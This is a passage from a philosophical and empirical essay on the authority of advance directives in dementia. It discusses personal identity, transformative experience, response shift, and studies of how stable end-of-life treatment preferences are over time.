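That answers Dresser's radical claim, but it doesn't show that the directive is binding. Each of us is the same individual we were at seven, yet nobody feels obliged to carry out the plans we made then for our adult lives. The author and the patient may have to be the same individual for a directive to have authority, but that authority must come from something else.

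The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit that a person's unity is practical. We each have one body to act with and projects that take years to complete, so we have to act as one agent whether or not our memories and values stay the same. If she is right, a later self can be estranged from an earlier one and still be the same person. This fits Parfit's Russian rather well, since at fifty he may despise the ideals of his youth but is still the man who signed the document.

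Most conflicts over directives are better described as a person's estrangement from her earlier self than as her replacement by someone else. This does not settle which side a doctor should take, and the description is least secure for the patients Dresser had most in mind. If acting on plans unites a person, a patient who can no longer make or follow any plan has little left to unite her with the person who wrote the directive.

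### Caring less about a distant self

McMahan accepts that the author and the patient are the same individual but denies that identity is what matters here. He takes the argument from Parfit. Suppose surgeons could divide a woman's brain and transplant each half into a new body, so that two people woke up with her memories and character. She cannot be both of them, since they are two people. Yet she could rationally look forward to both lives as we look forward to our own. Our special concern for our own future must therefore depend on the relations that usually accompany identity, not on identity itself.

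Some of these relations are psychological, and McMahan uses an imaginary medical choice to show that they matter. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her painlessly within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, but would erase all her memories and radically change her character and values. Those years alone would be better than her entire life without the treatment. McMahan thinks most people would at least doubt that accepting would be wise, because the long future seems too much like someone else's. Readers who would accept at once have some reason to doubt the rest of his argument.

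To work out how much a future event should matter to someone now, when they are thinking only of themselves, McMahan therefore multiplies the value it will have for them when it happens by the strength of the relations between now and then. The multiplier is 1 when these relations are at full strength and a fraction when they are weaker. He calls the result a time-relative interest. McMahan holds that rationality requires people to discount their future in this way, whereas Parfit held only that they may do so without being irrational.

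Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's interest in not living on with dementia is 10, and that the contented patient she becomes has an interest of 3 in staying alive. If her connection to that patient is 0.2, multiplying her interest by the connection discounts it to 2, which is less than the patient's 3. The two interests would be equal if the connection were 0.3.

The discount applies to the good and bad things that will happen during the dementia. McMahan says that someone at the onset should still be intensely concerned about the dementia itself, because it will take away most of the good future they would otherwise have had.

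DeGrazia suggested that a person's own story can strengthen her connection to her later self. If she sees the years of dementia as a true part of her life story, she has reason to care strongly about them. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that rational concern for oneself is not a matter of choice. A person can't acquire it for a stranger by including the stranger in her autobiography, so the same method shouldn't strengthen a weak connection to her own future self.

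### Why McMahan still sides with the earlier self

McMahan concludes that doctors should let the contented patient in his example die, even though he thinks it would be better for her to go on living. The patient, who had devoted her life to creative intellectual work, is much like Margo, except that she also says she wants to live. McMahan rejects Dworkin's claim that dying would be best for her, because he thinks that what is good for her now depends mainly on her present nature.

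McMahan's main reason is that the discount does not apply to what she was trying to prevent. At onset, she should discount pain in late dementia because it would affect only her distant future self. But a long dementia would also determine what kind of life her earlier years belong to, and he thinks this can change the meaning and value of those years. That harm falls directly on her earlier self, so her interest stays at 10 in the invented numbers.

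He adds that the earlier part of her life was much longer and more unified, and she was then rational and autonomous. Her present interest is also weak, because little good lies ahead of her, and even that counts for less since she is only loosely connected to her self in the months to come. If those months hold good worth 6 and her connection to them is 0.5, her interest in them is 3.

Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, argues that McMahan is inconsistent, because if weak relations make the life as a whole matter less, they should also weaken the directive, and the doctors should not follow it. Whether this is fair depends on whether later dementia harms the earlier years, which is doubtful. If a patient finished a book at forty, the book is no worse because she could not read it at eighty. McMahan would answer that her earlier years would still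 belong to a lesser whole. But Hawkins's objection to Dworkin also applies here, since a life can make a less satisfying whole without being worse for the person living it.

The greater length and unity of the earlier part of a life do not seem to give it authority over the later part either. If a lawyer retires at sixty and contentedly does nothing, her thirty-five years of ambition do not entitle anyone to make her work. She has the final say because she can still decide for herself. This suggests that McMahan's argument, much like Dworkin's, depends on the difference in capacity between the earlier and later self.

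Jaworska accepts, for the sake of argument, that the patient is no longer a person, but still thinks the patient's interest in survival can outweigh the earlier self's interest in the shape of her life story. She doubts that a period of senility can do much damage to a successful life. She also argues that survival is the more vital interest, and an active one, because the patient is still there to have a stake in it.

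McMahan's low estimate of the patient's interest is most convincing for someone who lives from moment to moment and retains nothing. It is much less convincing for Ruth, the patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's who thinks it important to spend time with her daughter, and Jaworska has the stronger argument about patients like her. If Ruth is looking forward to a visit on Sunday, she has the kind of link to her own future that McMahan says matters.

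### Whether a directive's authority fades

If connection is a matter of degree, one might follow Ott and let a directive's authority weaken as the connection weakens. The simplest rule would multiply the strength of the earlier interest by the remaining connection, as in the example of 10 and 0.2.

This rule fails for the patients living wills were first meant for. A permanently unconscious patient has no psychological connection to anyone, so her directive would have no authority. McMahan avoids this result by recognising respect for a person's autonomous preferences as a second reason to follow directives. People's wishes about their property and burial still carry authority after death, when no connection remains. He holds that a directive is decisive for someone in a permanent coma, since following it doesn't conflict with her good.

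The simple rule would also weaken directives for reasons unrelated to dementia. A woman who signs at forty-five and has a stroke at eighty may have changed a great deal before the stroke without losing any of her abilities. California's first statute had a similar effect because it made directives expire after five years. But a healthy person can sign again, and if she doesn't, it may be only because she hasn't changed her mind.

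A directive would not necessarily keep losing authority as the disease advances, because the patient's interest in her own future also shrinks. If her earlier interest is 10, a connection of 0.2 reduces its weight to 2, which is less than a present interest of 3. A year later the connection may be 0.1 and the present interest 0.5, so the earlier interest outweighs the present one by 1 to 0.5. By this calculation, a directive is weakest in the middle stages, when the patient has changed a lot but still has much to live for.

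Part of a directive's authority comes from the author's interest in her own future, and that part seems able to fade. The part that comes from her having made the choice does not seem to fade in the same way. Facts about identity do not settle how far that choice alone can justify acting against a conscious patient's interests, which is the old disagreement with Dworkin. The part that fades still matters in practice, because treatments differ in how much they benefit the patient. Suppose the author's wish to avoid all life support now has a weight of 2. It would not justify refusing a course of tablets worth 3 to the patient, but it would justify refusing weeks on a ventilator that would frighten her and be worth only 1.

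## Whether anyone can judge in advance a life they have not lived

A patient who refuses an operation knows what her life is like at the time, but someone who refuses treatment for a dementia she does not yet have is judging a life she has never lived, and she may be badly wrong about it. This objection applies even if she will still be the same individual and an autonomous choice can bind her later self. Doctors do not rely on a patient's consent when she has seriously misunderstood the treatment, so perhaps they should not rely on a directive whose author misunderstood the illness.

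### Transformative experience

Most of the recent debate uses the American philosopher L. A. Paul's concept of a transformative experience. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul defines this as an experience that both teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have imagined beforehand, and changes some of the central things they care about. Paul's examples include having a first child, fighting in a war and gaining sight after a life of blindness.

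Suppose a woman who is happy without children wonders whether to have one. She can only find out what motherhood would be like for her by becoming a mother. She now prefers her life as it is, but if she has a child, she will probably come to value motherhood more than the life she gave up.

She might try to settle the matter with a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. But that preference is likely to change too, since parents usually love their children and are glad that they do. Paul concludes that there may be no neutral fact about what a transformed person prefers, only what she preferred before and what she prefers afterwards.

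### Walsh's argument about dementia

Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, applies this idea to a real patient, Mrs Black. She was eighty-five, had mid-stage dementia and could not recall her relatives' names or faces. But her nurses thought her exceptionally happy, and she took great pleasure in her days at the care home. Then she developed a serious bacterial infection. She had earlier wanted no life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her friends and family.

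Walsh's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before people have dementia, they cannot adequately imagine what living with it will be like for them.
2. Living with it changes what they care about, including what treatment they want.
3. Nobody can tell whether such a change comes from damage to the brain or from the experience of having dementia.
4. Doctors should therefore take the new preferences seriously and give the directive less weight.

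The third premise gives the conclusion only limited support. If nobody can tell where a new preference came from, that is a reason to be cautious about the new preference as well as the old one.

Walsh also points out that clinicians are reluctant to follow directives that would harm a patient with dementia, and counts the argument's fit with this practice in its favour. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, objects that common practice among doctors is not a guide to ethics, since they also commonly fail to discuss costs with patients and treat overweight patients with bias. Persad adds that doctors' distrust of directives may partly reflect a preference for making the decisions themselves.

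Walsh's article drew seventeen published commentaries, and some of them deny that dementia transforms people. Jox (2020), in *Living will versus will to live?*, argues that an experience can transform someone only if they store it, remember it and compare it with others. A religious experience will not change a man's life if he cannot keep it in mind. In advanced dementia, Jox says, experiences are largely disconnected from one another. Patients lose long-range preferences that come from their values and life history, and keep or acquire short-range ones. A vegetarian with dementia may want the meat on her plate because it smells delicious, without having reconsidered her reasons for not eating animals.

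Walsh concedes that some patients with severe dementia may not fit Paul's account, but maintains that most people with dementia do. A person may need to remember an event to realise that it has changed them, but not to be changed by it. Survivors of childhood abuse, for instance, often do not remember what happened. This is a fair answer to Jox's point about memory, but it does not show that the vegetarian has acquired a new value rather than lost an old one.

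Jox's point affects only the second premise. Even if dementia is purely destructive, people who later develop it may still be wrong beforehand about how it will feel, and that is enough for the objection from ignorance.

Persad thinks the first premise is too hasty. Some dementias are reversible, and people who have recovered from one could describe it. Such reports would help, although these people may remember little and would be looking back with their old values restored. A healthy person can also learn a good deal by spending time with a relative who has dementia.

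None of this tells her exactly what dementia will be like for her, but she may not need to know that. A competent patient may refuse an amputation that would save her life, even though she has never lived without a leg. If such ignorance invalidated a refusal, it would invalidate the patient's too. Mrs Black's case is different because she went on to live the life in question and seemed to like it.

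Paul infers from Mrs Black's contentment that she now prefers treatment. Jox calls inferring intentions from emotions a fallacy, and notes that many old people with intact minds refuse life-sustaining treatment although they are content with their lives. If Mrs Black expected to be miserable, her cheerfulness is good evidence that she was wrong, but it is weaker evidence that she wants antibiotics.

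The objection also applies to people who ask in advance for every possible treatment, since they have no better idea of what dementia is like. In the end Walsh favoured a proposal by Sara Goering, another commentator, to permit directives but treat them as advisory. Two others, Lanphier and Fyfe, had already called this kind of middle position untenable, because the law must either give directives force or not. That seems too strict, since the law could make a directive binding when its author plainly understood the condition and advisory when she did not, although somebody would have to judge what she had understood.

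### How badly people misjudge life with illness

Many people with serious illnesses and disabilities rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect, a pattern researchers call the disability paradox. Albrecht and Devlieger, who introduced the term in 1999, interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. Earlier research by the same stroke team found that over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some lasting disability, called their health good or excellent.

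These figures should make a healthy person less confident that disability would ruin her life. But nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's respondents with more serious disabilities did not report a good quality of life, so a pessimistic prediction would have been right for some of them.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes two mistakes behind such forecasts. One is the focusing illusion, in which people think only about what would change. Someone who imagines using a wheelchair thinks about stairs and forgets that she would still have her friends and her music. The other is underestimating how well they would adapt. Patients may also use rating scales differently from healthy people, but the research suggests this is not the main reason for the gap between the two groups' ratings.

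The size of the gap is less certain than the term "paradox" suggests. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between how patients and the public value health states, and a later, larger one that found one. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) suspected that most of the difference comes from how the valuations are measured.

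Research on dementia usually compares patients' ratings of their own lives with ratings by a relative or professional carer. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* analysed data on 1,330 people with dementia in Europe, 854 of them receiving care at home and 476 in nursing homes. Patients rated their quality of life at an average of 33.2 on a scale from 13 to 52, and carers rated it at 29.8.

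Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, used a meta-analysis of 96 studies to examine whether the gap between carers' and patients' ratings depends on the question carers answer. The gap was about 0.53 standard deviations when carers gave their own opinion and 0.25 when they tried to answer as the patient would.

*Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* (2025), a commentary on these results, suggests that relatives may be comparing the patient with the person she was before the illness. If so, someone writing a directive may well make the same mistake, because she too is judging dementia by the standards of her present life. The studies did not test this directly, since they did not ask healthy people to predict their lives with dementia and then follow them into the illness.

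Self-ratings also become harder to get as the disease advances. The commentary reports that patients with moderate to severe dementia often give inconsistent answers when they repeat the EQ-5D-5L, a widely used health questionnaire. DEMQOL is another questionnaire, and its developers recommend using only the carer's version for severe dementia. So the evidence that people with dementia are happier than they look comes mainly from those who can still answer questions, but many directives are about the stage when people no longer can.

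### Response shift

Psychologists use the term response shift for a change in the standard by which someone rates their own life. Suppose a keen runner rates his life at 8 out of 10. A spinal injury puts him in a wheelchair and his rating falls to 3. Two years later it is 8 again, although his legs are no better. He may now care more about his family and less about sport, or he may have started comparing himself with other patients.

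Whether this is adaptation or loss depends on how his standard changed. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value states of health, quotes the philosopher Paul Menzel on both possibilities. Illness may prompt people to adopt "a more insightful definition of their health", in which case the runner has learned something he could not see before the accident. But people may also keep themselves happy by wanting only what they think they can still achieve. A prisoner who stops wanting to go outside may rate his life more highly, but he has still lost something that mattered. If the runner's 8 has a similar explanation, he is coping well, but he may still have been right to dread the injury.

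Some writers have described the changed wishes of people with dementia as a response shift. Jongsma, Sprangers and van de Vathorst (2016), in *The implausibility of response shifts in dementia patients*, reject this model and conclude that doctors cannot simply set such patients' directives aside. Jongsma separates preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from wishes, which come and go. As Sergeant reports the view, people with dementia can have wishes but probably can't form new preferences. Jongsma also distinguishes choosing new priorities from losing old ones. On this distinction, the runner has chosen new priorities, while a patient who forgets that she ever cared about her intellect has only lost an old one.

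Sergeant replies with a second version of the story of Carl, the teacher who refused life-extending care in advance, in which Carl develops Alzheimer's instead of having a car crash. He enjoys the newspaper and the birds, no longer fears his condition and says he has "learned to enjoy the experiences I have left". He sounds much like the runner, because he still compares his life with what it was and judges it. A patient who smiles at the birds but can't make that comparison gives much less evidence that she has adopted a new standard. Her pleasure is just as real, and counts towards her welfare, but it doesn't show that she has reconsidered her refusal.

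### Pettigrew's weighted average

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to make decisions when one's values are going to change. The proposal treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says that whichever self has to decide should value an outcome at a weighted average of how much each self values it.

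We can apply this method to a woman of seventy who is deciding whether her directive should refuse antibiotics if she develops dementia. At forty she thought that doctors should always prolong life. She now thinks that a life with dementia would be a disaster. If she develops dementia, she will be content. Going without treatment has a value of 0, so a positive number favours treatment and a negative number favours refusal. The numbers are invented.

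| Self | Value of treatment | Weights, first sum | Weights, second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At forty | +2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Now, at seventy | −8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Later, with dementia | +6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | −1.8 | +1.0 |

The first sum is 0.4 − 4.0 + 1.8 = −1.8, so she should refuse treatment. The second is 0.4 − 2.4 + 3.0 = 1.0, so she should accept it. Her values are the same in both sums, and only the weights differ.

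Pettigrew leaves open whether the self who is deciding should count for more than the others, and whether past selves should count at all. Most of the dispute over directives is about those questions. Dworkin would give the patient with dementia little or no weight on this decision, while Dresser would give her a great deal. Pettigrew's method also needs a common scale, which response shift makes hard to find. If the woman's standard for a good life drops as she becomes ill, her later +6 may not mean what a +6 would have meant at seventy.

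The sum can still be used to show how ignorance affects the decision. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 60% chance of a contented dementia, in which treatment is worth +6 to her, and a 40% chance of a wretched one, in which it is worth −4. The expected value of treatment to her later self is then 3.6 − 1.6 = +2. With the second set of weights, the total is 0.4 − 2.4 + 1.0 = −1.0, so she should now refuse.

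Years later she has dementia, and her daughter can see that she is content. The uncertain +2 becomes +6 again, so treatment comes out ahead under the same weights. The woman could therefore be right to sign the refusal and her daughter right to override it, even if they agree about whose values count. This seems the best case for giving a surrogate some discretion over a directive based on a guess about how life will feel.

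### Refusals that do not depend on a forecast

Some directives don't rest on such a guess. The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh imagines himself with dementia, happily watching the Teletubbies, and says this happiness would be the "culmination" of the horror. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, quote this remark in reply to Walsh. Studies of cheerful patients give someone like den Hartogh no reason to reconsider, since he has already assumed he would be one of them. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* suggests that Margo, too, probably knew that people can enjoy life with dementia.

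Drawing on the philosopher Agnes Callard, Persad gives a related reason for rejecting dementia in advance. On Paul's approach, people should decide whether to have a transformative experience by asking whether they value discovering what it is like. Callard objects that this ignores what the experience consists of. A woman can want to be transformed by motherhood but not by emigration or dementia, and she can have good reasons for this without having experienced all three.

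Whether this reply works depends on why the person refused. Mrs Black might have refused treatment for any of these reasons:

- She expected to be lonely and frightened among people she did not recognise. Her happiness shows that she was mistaken, and the refusal loses most of its support.
- She did not want her family to spend years visiting someone who no longer knew them. Her own happiness does not affect this reason, though it would weaken if the visits turned out to be a pleasure to them.
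- She thought that a life in which she did not know her own family was not worth prolonging, however pleasant it was. Her happiness does not contradict this at all.

The objection also has some force against the third reason, because people can be ignorant about what is valuable as well as about how they will feel. The runner may have sincerely believed that life without sport was not worth living. He misjudged his future mood, but he also failed to see what else could matter to him. Mrs Black may not have known that she could love somebody's company without knowing who they were. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) challenges the assumption, common among defenders of directives, that life after the onset of dementia has relatively little value.

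But the runner corrected his own values, and it is doubtful that Mrs Black could have done the same. If she could not, someone else has to decide that her considered view of a worthwhile life was mistaken, a power doctors don't have over competent patients. If she still valued things in Jaworska's sense, she could make the correction herself, and a surrogate would have good reason to act on it.

The objection from ignorance is therefore strong against a directive based on an expectation of misery, but much weaker against one that is explicitly meant to stand even if the person later seems happy. Many directives give no reason, so the family has to guess. Jox recommends that people newly diagnosed with dementia learn how the illness usually develops, then state whether their directive or their later behaviour should prevail if the two seem to conflict. Persad warns against disregarding such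 instructions, because if people expect doctors to set their directives aside, some may choose an assisted death earlier than they otherwise would, while they still have the capacity to ask for it.

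## How often stated treatment preferences change

A directive can also be wrong because the person who signed it changed her mind while she could still decide for herself, but never rewrote the document. Neither side of the philosophical debate would have doctors follow it then, since even Dworkin lets a competent change of mind cancel an earlier refusal. Researchers have studied for decades how often preferences change by asking people about their wishes more than once, and their results range from hardly any change to change in most patients.

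### Three sets of findings

For about ten years, the standard view was that most treatment preferences last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had followed people's wishes over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illnesses.

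Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients, and in ten of them at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. In their view, care planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. Their result is surprising because all these patients were seriously ill, and seriously ill patients had the more stable preferences in the 2014 review.

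Preferences were most stable in a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018). The researchers sent a questionnaire every eighteen months from 2005 to 2011 to 5,726 people who already had a directive. In each of the last four rounds, about 97% of those who had recently experienced a life event, such as an illness or a bereavement, said their views about the end of life had not changed or had become stronger.

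Of the Dutch respondents, 4,463 belonged to Right to Die-NL, which supplies forms for refusing treatment and for requesting euthanasia in advance. The other 1,263 belonged to a Christian patients' association whose "wish-to-live statement" rejects both futile treatment and any act intended to end life. Preferences were equally stable in both groups, so the result does not depend on one set of beliefs.

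The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different cutoffs for stability. A study in which 40% of patients changed their preferences would be neither among Auriemma's 17 stable studies nor among Murali's ten unstable ones. The researchers also counted different things.

### What counts as a change

Auriemma and colleagues combined studies that reported the share of people whose preferences stayed the same with studies that reported the share of preferences that stayed the same. These percentages can differ widely. If a questionnaire asks about six treatments and each answer has a 90% chance of being the same next time, then 90% of preferences are stable, but only 53% of people keep all six, assuming the answers change independently. Kohut and colleagues, whom van Wijmen and colleagues cite, made this point in the title of a 1997 article, "although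 most preferences do not change, most people change some of their preferences".

Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if she later returned to her first answer. When a study gave several figures, they used the highest. If 20% of patients in a study changed their minds about resuscitation, 25% about ventilators and 40% about tube feeding, they would record 40%. This method exaggerates how often a typical preference changes, though it is a reasonable way to find out whether any instability exists. A few of the studies, however, treated patients who dropped out as stable, which would make the figures too low.

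The 2025 review also covered more than treatment. Of its ten high-change studies, four were about life-sustaining treatments, four about broader goals such as living longer or staying independent, and two about where patients wanted to die. The 2014 review left out studies that dealt only with the place of care.

Studies differ widely on how often patients change their preferred place of death. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home*, a systematic review, reports that 20% of patients changed their preference overall. But 99 of 125 older patients in a Baltimore house-call programme did so, compared with 5 of 298 in three English hospices. These changes may not extend to treatment, since a woman who once wanted to die at home and now prefers a hospice may feel the same as before about ventilators.

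The count of ten studies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two of the studies used the same trial of heart failure patients in Singapore. Another, *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, counts the same as a study of several hundred people but had only 29 patients, 16 of whom changed their goals over four conversations in six months.

The Dutch figure has the opposite problem, because almost everything about the method makes preferences look more stable. Van Wijmen and colleagues asked people who reported a life event whether it had changed their views, rather than comparing their answers over time, and "no change" and "stronger" were a single answer. A respondent could therefore have switched from accepting antibiotics to refusing them and truthfully reported no change in her general outlook. The researchers acknowledge that they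 may have overestimated stability somewhat. Self-reports also depend on people noticing when their preferences change, and they may often not notice.

The 97% also applies to each eighteen-month period, not to the whole six years. If a different 3% of people had doubts or changed their minds in each of the four periods, the total would still be low, at 12%.

The members of these associations were probably unusually committed. Only about 7% of Dutch people had a directive at the time, and these respondents had also joined an organisation that campaigns on the subject or provides forms. Anyone who ended their membership left the study, so the results may omit some of the people who changed their minds most completely.

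Members' revisions to their directives suggest slightly more change than they reported. In each period, 6% to 10% of the Right to Die-NL members who had been through a life event altered their directive or wrote a new one, although fewer than 2% said their views had changed. Some may have been making an old wish more precise. The association also published new versions of its forms during the study, which would have prompted some members to sign again without changing their minds.

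### Why asking more often finds more change

The share of patients found to have changed a preference can depend heavily on how many times researchers ask. Suppose patients choose between two options, such as accepting and refusing a ventilator, and each patient has a 15% chance of switching between one interview and the next. The chance that a patient never switches over six intervals is 0.85⁶, or about 38%, so about 62% of patients would switch at least once.

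But many of the patients who changed their answer have switched back. The share whose latest answer differs from their first is (1 − 0.7⁶) ÷ 2, or 44%, where 0.7 is 1 minus twice the chance of switching. A researcher who counted any change would correctly report that most patients were unstable, while one who compared the first and last answers of the same patients would correctly report that most were stable.

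Now suppose that nobody ever changes their mind, but that 8% of answers are wrong at random, because the patient misheard the question, was tired or ticked the wrong box. A patient looks perfectly stable only if all seven of her answers are right or all seven are wrong. The chance of that is 0.92⁷ + 0.08⁷, or about 56%. Random error alone would make the other 44% seem to have changed their minds at least once.

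The table gives the percentage of patients who would seem to have changed in each example, depending on how many times somebody asks them.

| Number of answers | Real switching: any change | Real switching: last differs from first | Errors only: any change | Errors only: last differs from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 39% | 33% | 28% | 15% |
| 7 | 62% | 44% | 44% | 15% |

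Researchers cannot distinguish a real change in a patient's preference from random error with only two answers, but they can with seven, because only real changes accumulate. If the last answer differs from the first no more often after seven interviews than after two, the patients probably have settled views that the questionnaire measures badly.

The studies in the 2025 review assessed patients' preferences between two and seven times. At least half the patients changed their preferences in seven of the twelve studies with more than two assessments, compared with three of the thirteen with only two. Among the fifteen studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good quality, each extra assessment was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing (confidence interval 2 to 12). In the table, from two answers to seven, the figure for any change rises by about 6 points per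 answer in the errors-only example and by about 9 with real switching. Both fall within the confidence interval, so the review's result is compatible with either example.

Murali and colleagues found no association between changes in patients' wishes and length of follow-up. If wishes drifted steadily, longer studies should find more change, so this result fits random error, or wishes that go up and down from week to week, better than it fits gradual change in one direction. They also mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every twelve hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and mood. With only fifteen studies, though, they describe their own statistical results as exploratory.

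Random error would be a problem for directives, since people usually sign a directive only once and may do so on a bad day. But they presumably take more care over a legal document than over a question partway through a survey, so an error rate estimated from interviews is probably too high for directives.

### Answers several years apart

Studies that compare people's answers years apart are the most useful for someone reading an old living will. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022) used a nationally representative sample of older Americans. Participants said whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill, at the end of life and severely disabled, and whether they would want it if they were in severe pain. Just over 600 people answered each question in both 2012 and 2018. The share who gave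 the same answer both times was 86% for disability and 76% for pain.

Those percentages include many answers that would match by chance, because most people refuse treatment in both scenarios. In the full national sample, about 16% wanted treatment in the disability scenario. If everyone in 2018 had answered at random in those proportions, about 73% would still have matched their earlier answer. The observed 86% is clearly better than chance, but only by about 13 percentage points.

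The national percentages barely changed. In the pain scenario, 27.4% wanted treatment in 2012 and 27.0% in 2018. About a quarter of the people who answered twice had switched, but the switches in each direction roughly cancelled out. A hospital that surveyed its patients every few years could therefore see the same totals each time and wrongly conclude that individual patients had not changed their minds.

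People who first refused treatment were the least likely to change their answers. Six years later, 92% still refused it when asked about disability, and 86% when asked about pain. Skolarus and colleagues give no matching figure in their summary for people who first wanted treatment. If the people who answered twice were divided in 2012 much like the national sample, only about half of those who first wanted treatment would still have wanted it in 2018.

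A long-running study of doctors found a similar difference. In 1999 and again in 2002, Wittink, Morales and colleagues surveyed 818 physicians who had studied at Johns Hopkins University (*Stability of preferences for end-of-life treatment after 3 years of follow-up*, 2008). Their average age at the start was 69. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had to imagine having irreversible brain damage that left them unable to speak understandably or recognise people. In this scenario, they had no terminal illness and might live like that for a long time. This is closer to advanced dementia than the scenarios in most survey questions.

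The researchers sorted the doctors into three groups by how much treatment they wanted. A doctor in the group wanting the least had an 80% chance of being in the same group three years later. The chance was 50% for the middle group and 41% for the group wanting the most. Here too, the size of each group stayed about the same.

These doctors knew far more about brain damage and ventilators than most people who sign directives, so ignorance of the treatments probably doesn't explain their changes. But 92% of them were white men, and other patients may differ. *Advance Directives, Medical Conditions, and Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Physicians* (2019), a follow-up of the same cohort, covered four surveys over twelve years and found that the chances of moving between groups did not vary over time. It found that 61% of the doctors wanted the least treatment, 25% were in the middle and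 14% wanted the most. If those shares are combined with the earlier chances of staying in each group, about two thirds of the doctors would be in the same group after three years.

The 2014 review also found that people generally kept to refusals of treatment more than to requests for it. In one small study in the 2025 review, however, patients were more likely to change their goals if they had first preferred less intensive treatment. Still, most of the evidence suggests that an old refusal is a better guide to what the person wants now than an old request for every possible treatment.

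Random error alone can make refusals of treatment look more stable than requests for it, because mistaken answers make up a larger share of a small group than of a large one. The difference therefore doesn't show that people who refuse treatment hold their views more firmly. Suppose that nobody changed their mind between 2012 and 2018, that 9% of people really wanted treatment if severely disabled, and that 8% of answers were wrong each time. Then about 85% of people would give the same answer twice, including 91% of those who first refused treatment and 53% of those who first asked for it. These numbers are close to the American results.

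A doctor with a six-year-old directive may not need to know whether the patient later changed her mind or never quite meant what she wrote. In either case, if she asked for life support, the chance that she would still have asked for it before she lost capacity may be not much better than even. This is a reason to look for other evidence of her wishes, but a weak reason to withhold the treatment, because doctors can start life support and stop it later, but they can't bring back a patient who died without it.

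Fewer people seem to change what their documents say. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) used another large American survey, in which 5,646 older people had reported more than once whether their living wills limited treatment. Over eight years, 700 of them, or 12%, changed their position. Some of the rest may have changed their minds without updating their documents.

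### Ratings and rankings

Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, found both stability and instability in the same patients. They recruited frail older people in south London who had recently been seriously unwell, and 82 of them, with a median age of 84, answered the first questionnaire. It asked about six aims of care: living longer, having a better quality of life, staying independent, being comfortable, supporting the people close to them and keeping out of hospital. Participants rated each aim's importance from 0 to 4, then chose the most important. They answered again after twelve and twenty-four weeks.

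Between 61% and 86% of participants kept a stable rating, depending on the aim. But 82% of those who answered at least twice changed their choice of the most important aim at some point. Each time the researchers asked again, about two thirds of participants chose a different aim from the time before.

The test for stability was stricter for top choices than for ratings. A top choice had to be the same every time, while a rating could move by up to one point over the whole study, so a patient could go from 3 to 4 and back and still count as stable.

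Most participants also thought that nearly everything on the list was important, which made it hard to choose. Suppose a man cares equally about his comfort and his independence and picks one at random on three occasions. He has a 75% chance of giving at least two different answers, and with three equally important aims the chance is 89%. The observed 82% lies between these figures. This man's answers can change even though his values haven't, because he has no settled ranking and has to invent one each time he is asked.

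Doctors consult a directive when a patient's aims conflict, so they usually need a ranking, such as "I would rather be comfortable than live longer", more than a rating, such as "I want to be comfortable". But rankings seem to be less reliable. Etkind and colleagues similarly warn that clinicians may need to ask again regularly when they use ReSPECT, a British planning process that asks patients to weigh length of life against quality of life.

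Participants' ratings of living longer, the subject of most living wills, were the least stable. Only 61% of participants rated it steadily, and the others moved in both directions. Ratings also tended towards the two ends of the scale, so some participants were moving between wanting a longer life very much and hardly caring about it. These changes are harder to explain as indecision between equally important aims, because participants rated living longer separately from the other five. The study gives real grounds to doubt what a document signed before the illness says about this wish.

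### People who can no longer answer

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who could still make their own decisions. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, mapped 40 studies of how older people's wishes change. Of the 39 they analysed in detail, 34 came from North America or Europe, and only two set out to recruit people over eighty. In the twenty studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white. Many studies recruited people living at home who were not yet facing end-of-life decisions.

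The methods described in Robinson's review would leave out most people without capacity, though the review does not list them among the gaps. Researchers collected preferences mainly through interviews and questionnaires, and a person who cannot understand a question about ventilators cannot give an answer to compare with her earlier one. The review did not cover decisions made by surrogates.

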